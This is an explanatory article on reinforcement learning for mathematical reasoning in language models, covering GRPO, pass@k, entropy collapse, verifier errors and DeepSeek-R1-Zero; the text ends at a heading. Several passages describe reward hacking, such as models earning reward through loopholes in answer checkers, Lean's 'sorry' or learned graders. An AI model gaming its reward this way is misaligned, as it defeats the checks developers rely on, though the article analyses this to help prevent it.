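# Reinforcement learning for mathematics: how rewards are designed, and whether models learn to reason

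## How reinforcement learning is applied to mathematics

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and reward. The system acts, a rule gives the outcome a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In mathematics, the system is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), the action is a written solution to a problem, and the score measures how good the solution is. Developers widely adopted this training from late 2024 onwards, and models solve many more competition problems after it than before. Researchers disagree about whether the training teaches models to reason in a way that carries over to new problems or mostly makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

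### The training loop

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it, and the model computes again on the longer text. A solution is a few hundred to many thousands of such steps. If x is the problem and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of the solution, the probability of the whole solution is a product:

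P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Because each pick is random, the same model produces different solutions to the same problem, some right and some wrong, and reinforcement learning uses that variety.

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict text, including mathematical text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a three-step cycle: sample several answers to each of several questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat with the same questions. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, the number it receives is its reward, and whatever assigns the reward is the verifier. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A rollout lists the eight primes, adds them up and, by convention, puts the answer, 77, in a box at the end so that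 a short program can find it. The program compares the boxed number with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1. A rollout that wrongly counted 1 as a prime would end in 78 and get 0. Because a program can compute the reward by checking the output, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. For each rollout, the training software calculates which small changes to the parameters would make that text more probable. It applies those changes if the rollout scored better than expected and makes the opposite changes if it scored worse. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, judges each rollout against the other rollouts on the same problem. Each change is small, so a run needs many of them. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a run of 10,400 steps,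 with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million rollouts.

Supervised fine-tuning, the older way to teach a model to solve problems, trains the model to imitate existing solutions. This is called distillation when a stronger model wrote the solutions. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each individual token in the given solution. Reinforcement learning scores the whole response, and it also gives negative feedback by making low-scoring responses less probable. Lambert draws this contrast for the related method that rewards responses people prefer, and it also applies to RLVR.

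The two methods also need different training data. Fine-tuning requires worked solutions, which are expensive to write. Answer matching requires only a problem and its answer, without prescribing the steps between them. DeepSeek-AI skipped fine-tuning in one run because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explores. Rejection sampling combines the two methods. Developers sample many solutions from the model, use a reward to discard the low-scoring ones, and fine-tune the model to imitate the rest.

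### Informal and formal mathematics

Most mathematics that people write is informal. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) use "informal" to describe the mathematics in textbooks, research papers and online forums, where symbols get much of their meaning from the surrounding prose. An informal solution ends in either an answer, such as 77, or the conclusion of a proof. A simple program can check the answer, but even specialists find proofs hard to check. Yang and colleagues cite the lengthy review of mathematical manuscripts and the controversy over a proposed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory.

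Formal mathematics uses a language with a fixed grammar and fixed rules of inference, so a computer can check every step. The main such language in this field is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A Lean proof begins with the theorem as a goal. A person or an AI system enters a command called a tactic, and Lean replaces the goal with simpler goals or closes it. For example, an induction tactic can split the theorem that 0 + n = n for every natural number n into two goals. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, and the second is 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1, assuming 0 + n = n. Further tactics deal with these, and once no goals remain, a core program called the kernel checks the proof. Proofs can use Mathlib, a shared library with over 1.7 million lines of code according to *FATE* (2025), which presents a set of formal algebra problems.

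*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof accepted by the kernel establishes only one particular formal statement under the declared axioms and definitions. That statement may not mean the same thing as the original problem. This becomes a pressing concern when a program translates the prose into Lean, a task known as autoformalisation, because a translation can compile and have a valid proof even if it has changed the problem. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that some positive whole number has a certain property. If the translation also admits zero, and zero has the property, the translated statement is trivial to prove and the proof doesn't solve the original problem.

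Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because much of it is easy to check automatically. Lambert contrasts a question about the sum of primes with a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no single correct answer and requires a scorer to judge clarity and helpfulness. A computer can compare a model's number with the correct one millions of times without a human reader. Yang and colleagues liken formal systems to chess and Go, whose fixed rules also give a learning program automatic feedback. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned to write Lean proofs from this kind of feedback. But answer matching covers only part of mathematics. Yang and colleagues observe that almost all problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, have numeric answers, while none of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of research problems,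 do.

### Four kinds of reward

Four kinds of reward are in use:

- A final-answer reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one.
- A proof-checking reward goes to a formal proof that Lean accepts.
- A graded-proof reward is the mark that a proof grader, itself a language model, gives to a proof in ordinary mathematical prose.
- A process reward scores the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, its result.

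Language models also grade final answers that a simple program cannot compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) covers this use for problems in mathematics and physics.

All of these rewards are proxies for what the designer wants, and training optimizes the proxy. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that misses what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose the program in the primes example looked for 77 anywhere in the text instead of only in the box. A rollout that listed every whole number up to 100 would then earn full reward, and training would make such lists more common. Reading only the box prevents this.

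Proof checking needs similar care because Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and a verifier that only checked whether the file compiles would reward it. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026), a benchmark of Lean proofs, prevents this by accepting only proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Learned graders are more vulnerable, since no short rule defines what they reward. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a model that scores steps may come to favour plausible-looking steps over valid ones.

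### Measuring success over many attempts

Because sampling is random, a model may solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others. Pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

The two can differ enormously. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100, and 92% in 256.

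In practice nobody knows p. Estimating it from a few attempts and putting the estimate into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed an estimator without this bias. For each problem, generate n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

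and average over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, so the fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. With four attempts, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs. Three of them miss the correct attempt, and the estimate of pass@2 is 1/2. The cruder formula would give 1 − (3/4)², or 0.44. The estimator requires independent attempts and, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), an n that is reasonably large relative to k.

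Two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass@10. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 50%. A second model that solves every problem in half of its attempts also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%. Researchers who want to know what training has added to a model therefore look at both measures.

Pass@k also depends on how the attempts were sampled. Raising a setting called temperature makes the model choose less probable tokens more often, so its attempts vary more. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed. Comparing two models at a single temperature may therefore favour one of them.

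Another limitation of pass@k is that it counts a success even if nobody could have told which attempt was right. This hardly matters in Lean, because the checker identifies the valid proof. It matters a great deal for a numeric problem with an unknown answer, where a high pass@256 is a better indication of what the model can produce than of the performance a user would see.

### The benchmarks

Three sets of test problems recur in this research. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) describes MATH-500 as 500 test problems drawn at random from MATH, a collection of 12,500 school competition problems. The AIME consists of two 15-problem exams a year, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. MiniF2F contains competition-style problems that people translated into formal languages by hand. Its first version, described in *MiniF2F* (2021), has 244 problems for testing and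 244 for validation.

A year's set of AIME problems has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than three percentage points and small differences in score mean little. Correct answers can also come from guessing. A program that guessed uniformly among the thousand possible answers would hit the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

Another problem is contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. Testing on a recent competition reduces this risk. The 2025 AIME took place on February 6 and 12 of that year (*USA*, 2026), so training data collected before then cannot include its problems.

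Some of these tests are also now too easy to distinguish between the strongest systems. Manrique and colleagues report that the best prover solved 29.2% of miniF2F's test problems in 2021 and 99.6% four years later. Several leading developers no longer publish MATH-500 scores. The tests can still show what training changed in a small model that started with a much lower score.

### What "learning to reason" can mean

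The phrase covers at least four different achievements, and the evidence differs across them in kind and in strength.

The least demanding kind of improvement is greater reliability on problems the model can already sometimes solve. For example, a model that solved a problem in one of a hundred attempts before training might solve it in ninety afterwards. This effect, called sharpening, raises the probability of solutions that the base model already finds sometimes. Pass@1 rises, while pass@k for a large k may barely change. Lambert describes RLVR largely this way, as turning behaviours that rarely work in the base model into reliable ones. The evidence for sharpening is plentiful and fairly direct, because comparing accuracy on unseen problems before and after training is enough to show a gain.

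The claim that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve is stronger and harder to establish. Expansion means that the trained model solves problems the base model does not solve within a stated number of attempts. The definition needs that number because a model that gives every token some small probability would eventually write any solution. A run of failures also does not prove that a problem is beyond a model. If a base model's true success rate on a problem is 0.1%, it will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Evidence for expansion therefore depends on how many attempts the researchers allowed and which problems they chose.

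A model trained only on mathematics might also improve at tasks outside its training, such as legal or scientific questions. Whether this improvement, called transfer, has occurred cannot be determined from mathematics scores alone. Lambert reports that gains carry over to new questions and to some new domains, but DeepSeek-AI found that a model whose reinforcement learning covered only reasoning tasks remained limited at writing and open-ended question answering. The results depend largely on which subjects researchers test and what else the training included.

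Finally, "reasoning" can refer to the working itself. These models write a chain of thought, often a long one, before giving an answer, but the answer may not depend on it. Some of the text could have no effect, with other computations inside the model determining the answer, and Bista cautions that a chain of thought does not guarantee reasoning. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the model relied on the text, since the answer can be right either way. The most direct test is to change or remove parts of the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

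## What a reward can teach: the theory of the update

Every training step changes the model's parameters according to a formula called the policy gradient. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule for choosing tokens. The formula determines which solutions gain probability, which problems contribute nothing to the update, and how much harm a faulty verifier does. It is also the starting point for an argument that RLVR cannot take a model beyond what its base model could produce.

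### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the average reward. For a single problem x, this average is

J = Σ P(y | x) R(y)

The sum runs over every possible solution y, and R(y) is the reward for y. If rewards are 1 and 0, J is the model's chance of solving the problem. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J changes with each parameter, so a small step in its direction raises J. Since the reward for a given text doesn't depend on the parameters, only the probabilities contribute:

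∇J = Σ R(y) ∇P(y | x)

Nobody can add up a term for every possible text. But a rule of calculus, ∇P = P × ∇log P, turns the sum into one that sampling can estimate:

∇J = Σ P(y | x) × R(y) ∇log P(y | x)

This is an average over the model's own solutions, since each term is now weighted by the solution's probability. The training software estimates this average from a sample of rollouts. The term ∇log P(y | x) is the parameter change that makes y more probable.

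The formula never differentiates the reward, so any program can serve as the verifier. P(y | x) is a product of token probabilities, so ∇log P(y | x) is a sum with one term per token, and the same reward multiplies every term. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour along with the steps that mattered.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this version only pushes correct solutions up. Wrong ones lose probability indirectly, because the total must stay at 1. Subtracting a baseline B from every reward gives a less noisy estimate and pushes wrong solutions down directly. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the standard proof that subtracting B doesn't change the average update. The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients ∇P sum to zero.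 If B is the same for all solutions, its contribution to the average update is therefore B × 0 = 0.

### Advantages within a group

GRPO uses the average reward of a group of G rollouts as its baseline and gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. The two positive and six negative advantages add up to zero.

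If none of the eight is correct, or all of them are, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem at that step. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call these zero-advantage groups and use a few teacher-written solutions to avoid them.

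Groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong have no effect, and they are common. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight contains a success with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. At 0.1%, the probability is 0.8%. In general, a group is all right or all wrong with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this formula to the recorded success rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would have no effect. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted usable groups in actual training runs, also with eight attempts per group. Problems it classed as unlearnable produced an average of 2.14 usable groups per run, compared with 5.26 for easy problems. Some problems may therefore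 look unlearnable only because the model had few chances to learn from them.

Larger groups help but take more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 rollouts for its average update to reach 95% of what a very large group would give. A problem with a 5% success rate needs 69.

### How normalisation biases the update

The policy gradient does not require dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues object that this division gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model, where the standard deviation is small. They also object to GRPO's division by response length.

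Bay and Yearick work out exactly what the first division does. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one problem equals the group's standard deviation times a contrast, namely the average gradient of the correct rollouts minus that of the wrong ones. Without the division, the multiplier is the square of the standard deviation. For a group of eight, this gives:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier in GRPO | Multiplier without the division |
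|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The update as a whole is largest for an evenly split group. With the formula's division, a group of eight with one success counts 66% as much as an even split, up from 44% without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that the formula gives most emphasis to problems that are almost decided. This is true of individual rollouts, since the only correct one in a group of eight gets +2.65, but not of the group's total update.

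Whether this is a fault depends on the aim of training. Without the division, training raises the average success rate. With it, and with large groups, training raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, in which a percentage point gained at p = 5% counts about 2.3 times as much as one gained at 50%. A developer who wants progress on hard problems might therefore prefer to keep the division. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, GRPO raised success rates on the hardest problems, while the version without the division stalled on them. However, each simulated problem was a single adjustable number with no text, so the result confirms the algebra but is little evidence about language models.

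The length division is harder to defend. It spreads a rollout's advantage over its tokens, so in the group with two correct rollouts, a wrong solution of 200 tokens gets a push of −0.0029 per token and one of 2,000 tokens gets −0.00029. Long wrong solutions get off lightly, and among correct solutions the short ones gain most. Liu and colleagues tested a corrected method, Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisions. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions from MATH. Under GRPO, responses went on getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising, while Dr. GRPO prevented this runaway growth and made wrong responses much shorter. They also found the length bias in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations that they examined. (PPO, proximal policy optimization, is the older method from which GRPO derives.)

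Many researchers had read growing response length as a sign that a model was learning to reflect on its work. Some of the growth is a side effect of how the update is calculated, but not all of it, since responses also lengthened under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising.

### Limits on how far the model moves

Sampling rollouts is expensive, so training software often takes several steps on one batch. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts, and their rewards become a poorer guide to its behaviour. Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, limits the damage. Let r be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Each token then contributes

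min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" replaces r by the nearer limit if it falls outside the range. With ε = 0.2, a token in a successful rollout stops receiving an upward push once it is 1.2 times as probable as it was. A token in a failed rollout stops receiving a downward push at 0.8 times.

A limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one restricts rare tokens more in absolute terms. A token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, but one with probability 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. Clip-Higher uses an asymmetric clipping range to keep the model's outputs more varied. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) describes it as a core part of the DAPO training method.

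Some recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, P₀. The objective becomes the average reward minus λ × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log[P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] over the trained model's solutions. Liu and colleagues explain that this penalty came from training on human preferences, where a learned reward model is accurate only near the texts on which it was trained. They drop it because an answer-matching rule doesn't lose accuracy as the model changes. This reasoning is sound for an exact verifier but weaker for one with loopholes, because drift can lead a model to exploit them.

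How close the penalty keeps the trained model to the base model depends on λ. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the distribution that maximises the penalised objective. This distribution multiplies the base model's probability of every correct solution by the same factor, and its odds of success by e^(1/λ). If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the success rate under this distribution is about 2% for λ = 0.1 and 99.8% for λ = 0.05. A modest penalty therefore doesn't prevent the model from learning rare solutions, but training has to sample a solution before it can reward it.

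### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a verifier rewards a wrong solution with probability a (a false positive) and denies reward to a right one with probability b (a false negative). Right solutions then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. If the model's true success rate is p, the expected reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

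If a verifier accepts wrong solutions with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, the gradient of the expected reward is (1 − a − b) times the gradient of p, the probability of a right solution. As long as a + b is below 1, the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier but is smaller. For example, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of right ones gives an average update 70% as large. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the update but not its sign. A coin-flip reward has a = b = 0.5, so its average update is zero, which makes it surprising that some models have improved under random rewards.

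Individual updates can be much noisier than their average suggests. With the same verifier and a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, only about 7% of the rewarded rollouts are correct. A group of eight wrong solutions should have no effect, but 57% of the time the verifier rewards at least one of them, and training reinforces it. These mistaken updates cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to the signal from correct solutions.

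This assumes that errors fall at random among wrong solutions. Suppose instead that 10% of a model's solutions to a problem are correct, 5% use a trick that the verifier always accepts, and 85% are plainly wrong and always fail. The verifier also rejects one correct solution in ten. Its false-positive rate is 5 out of 90, or 5.6%, and its false-negative rate is 10%, so a + b is only 0.156. By the formula, this verifier looks good. But the trick earns an average reward of 1, while a correct solution earns 0.9. At first both become more common as plainly wrong solutions become rarer, and measured accuracy may well rise. Once the plainly wrong solutions are rare, the average reward exceeds 0.9, correct solutions have a negative average advantage, and the trick replaces them. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. Developers need to know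 whether some recognisable kind of wrong solution passes more often than a correct one.

### Falling entropy

RLVR tends to make a model's choices less varied. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures this variety. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06, and a certain choice has 0. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that entropy fell sharply early in training and that performance levelled off as entropy approached zero. They tested eleven open models with three training algorithms and no drift penalty. According to a summary of the work, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in the same period.

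Cui and colleagues fitted an equation to these runs:

score = d − c × e^H

The constants c and d depend on the model and the data. The score reaches its maximum, d − c, when entropy is zero. Because the relationship is exponential, equal drops in entropy raise the score by less as entropy gets lower. A fall from 1.0 to 0.9 raises the score about two and a half times as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0.

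The policy gradient explains why entropy usually falls. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives that, for a small update, the change in entropy is approximately the negative of the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Entropy therefore falls when training pushes up tokens that were already likely and rises when it pushes up rare ones. A model that is often right gets most of its rewards from likely tokens, so the first effect dominates. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) used this approximation to predict whether entropy would rise or fall between successive saved versions of a model, and was right in 42 of 44 cases.

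An RLVR update doesn't always lower the entropy of the model's outputs. Wu and colleagues state a theorem that it does, but one of their own examples contradicts it. If a model gives a wrong solution 90% of the time and the right one 10%, moving to 50–50 raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.69. The theorem's proof relies on an identity that holds if the base model spreads its probability evenly, but not in general. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the condition for an initial rise in entropy is that the better-rewarded strategies start out less probable.

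Low entropy also produces zero-advantage groups, because eight nearly identical solutions to a problem all get the same reward. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) followed models given different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, their pass@64 scores ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932. During GRPO training, the most heavily fine-tuned model wrote almost identical solutions within each group, and its pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.176 between steps 50 and 200.

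Experiments that keep entropy high suggest that the ceiling in the fitted equation comes from the training recipe rather than the model. Cui and colleagues restrained the updates on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the training software they used, one version of this method kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did. It raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion. In the fitted equation, higher entropy goes with a lower score, so the equation describes runs without such control, not a general trade-off between entropy and score. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also found better test scores after adding a term that rewards entropy.

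Too much entropy can also hurt training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that excessive randomness obscures the learning signal, and that Clip-Higher prevents the collapse but not a later stall. Token entropy is also a poor measure of how many different approaches a model takes. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL, a small model after long reinforcement learning, with the model it was trained from. Average token entropy had risen from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of the final answers had fallen from 1.30 to 0.66, while accuracy had risen from 54.5% to 65.4%. The trained model varied its wording more, but its final answers were more consistent, which is mostly good when a problem has one right answer.

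### Can training leave the base model's support?

The support of a model is the set of solutions to which it gives a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues argue that RLVR cannot add a correct solution to this set. Their proof has four premises:

1. Training starts from the base model, so at the start both have the same support.
2. Every rollout comes from the model in training.
3. A solution with zero probability never appears in a rollout.
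4. A solution that never appears contributes nothing to the update, so its probability stays at zero.

They apply the last two premises at each step and conclude that a solution with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability throughout training. So if both models had unlimited attempts, the trained model could not solve any problem that the base model could not.

The first premise is true by construction. The second holds for the standard methods but fails if developers mix in solutions from a teacher. The third is true but applies to almost nothing, because a language model computes its token probabilities with softmax, a function whose outputs are always above zero. The base model's support therefore contains essentially every text, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem, taken literally, does not rule out any correct proof that fits within the model's length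 limit.

The real gap is in the fourth premise. An unsampled solution contributes no term of its own to the gradient, but its probability can still change, because a language model uses the same parameters to determine the probabilities of all texts, and an update from one solution changes the others. The step would be valid for a model that stored a separate number for each solution in a table.

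Suppose a hard problem needs three unusual steps, and the base model takes each with a probability of 1%. The full solution then has a probability of one in a million, too low to find in any realistic number of rollouts. Suppose also that each step, on its own, solves some easier problems. The model solves those 1% of the time, which is often enough for it to learn from them. If training raises the probability of each step to 50%, and this carries over to the hard problem, the model will solve the hard problem 12.5% of the time. A group of eight rollouts then contains a success about two times in three, so the model can start learning from the hard problem as well. This would count as expansion under the definition, since the base model has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding the solution within 256 attempts, but it wouldn't contradict the support theorem.

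Wu and colleagues also offer a practical version of the argument. They choose a small threshold, such as 0.0001, treat solutions whose probability is below it as outside the "empirical support", and prove an upper limit on how probable such a solution can become in one idealised update. The limit depends on how far the model has already drifted from the base model. It includes the term √(2δ), where δ is the permitted KL divergence. That term reaches 1 when δ is 0.5, and the limit then excludes nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. For a solution of 5,000 tokens, a total divergence of 0.5 averages only 0.0001 per token, so the result is informative only for models that have barely moved from the base model.

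Sharpening is still easier than expansion, though expansion remains possible. Training reinforces only the solutions it samples. It seldom samples rare ones, and falling entropy can make them rarer still. The mathematics also doesn't settle whether models lose solutions. In the ideal reweighting, the probability of every correct solution rises by the same factor, so pass@k cannot fall at any k. Any fall in an actual run must come from something the ideal leaves out, such as a limited number of rollouts or updates that spill over from other problems.

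The main unknown in the three-step example is how training on easier problems affects performance on harder ones. It might raise the probability of the right step in a harder problem, leave it unchanged, or lower it by strengthening a competing habit. The policy gradient is compatible with all three. The outcome depends on how the model represents the steps and which problems its developers chose, and researchers can find out only by training and testing models.

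## Training on final answers

A final-answer reward depends only on a solution's result. This idea predates the current wave of reinforcement learning. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues published STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a form of rejection sampling that keeps a model's solutions if they end in the right answer. If the model failed on a problem, they showed it the answer as a hint and kept the explanation it then wrote if that led to the answer. They fine-tuned on the kept solutions, then repeated the cycle. STaR resembles the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones, and no baseline, since wrong solutions have no direct effect on the model.

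Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO, the older method, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished solution. GRPO instead samples several solutions to the same problem and uses their average reward. The supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), compares the two on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but came close to GRPO after tuning, so GRPO's main advantage there was that it needed less computation and tuning.

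### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. In a short template, the company told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but did not tell it how to reason. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs.

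The mathematics data consisted of 26,000 exam and competition questions, each with a number, expression or equation as its answer. DeepSeek-AI left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, according to the *Nature* supplement. The run also included coding, science and logic problems.

The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the most common of several answers counted as the model's answer. The preprint's figure for single attempts was 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Human competitors averaged 37.8%. On MATH, accuracy at the hardest of the five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy at the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there.

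Responses also grew steadily longer. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this growth "solely" to the model's own adaptation, but length and accuracy both jumped when the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400. A solution that hits the limit before stating its answer earns no accuracy reward, so the old limit had been penalising long solutions even when their reasoning was sound.

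R1-Zero was a single run, with no second run differing in one respect to compare it with. The result shows that the training as a whole worked, because a gain of 62 points is about 19 of the exam's 30 problems, far more than chance would produce, and the mathematics questions in training came from competitions held before 2023. It cannot show how much of the gain came from the accuracy reward, the format reward, the non-mathematical problems or the longer limit. A base model may also fail some questions because it rambles or never states an answer, and part of the gain could come from fixing that. Separating these causes would take further runs, such as one that rewarded only the format.

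Contamination is another possible explanation. The base model's training data extended to July 2024, several months after AIME 2024. DeepSeek-AI deleted any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, but acknowledges in the supplement that this filter misses paraphrases. Better evidence comes from the 2024 Chinese high school olympiad, which took place after the cutoff. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, scored 78.8% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base.

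DeepSeek-AI built R1 because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Training began with fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, two points above R1-Zero, so the extra stages added little accuracy on this exam.

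### How an answer checker works

The program that assigns the accuracy reward has to decide whether two pieces of text mean the same thing mathematically. It usually works in three steps:

1. **Extract the answer.** The program finds the box at the end of the solution and copies its contents.
2. **Normalise it.** It removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, dollar signs around formulas and alternative ways of typesetting a fraction.
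3. **Test equivalence.** It first compares the two texts character by character. If they differ, it can compare their numerical values within a small tolerance, or subtract one expression from the other and use an algebra program to see whether the difference simplifies to zero.

Suppose the stored answer is 1/2 and the model writes 2/4. The texts differ, but 2/4 − 1/2 simplifies to 0, so the checker accepts the answer.

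Each step can fail. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports that a checker may accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Rule-based checkers can also reject answers that mean the same thing as the stored answer. For example, a checker without rules for units will reject "180 minutes" if the stored answer is "3 hours".

Solutions with faulty reasoning can also earn full reward. Suppose a problem asks how many real solutions x³ = x has, and a rollout contains the argument that the answer is 3 because every cubic equation has three real solutions. That argument is wrong, since x³ = 1 has only one real solution, but the rollout earns full reward because 3 is the right answer here.

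One way to avoid parsing errors is to ask only for whole numbers. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite its training problems this way. In the paper's example, the original task is to find the smallest possible x given x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and the stored answer is 11 − 2√6. The rewritten problem gives the form of the answer as k − m√n, and the task becomes finding k + m + n, which is 19.

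The stored answer in this example is wrong. Completing the squares gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2. By coincidence, 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19, so the right answer and the wrong one both earn full reward. Adding the parts of an answer together gives a whole number that is easy to compare, but it discards information that could have exposed the mistake.

### How often checkers are wrong

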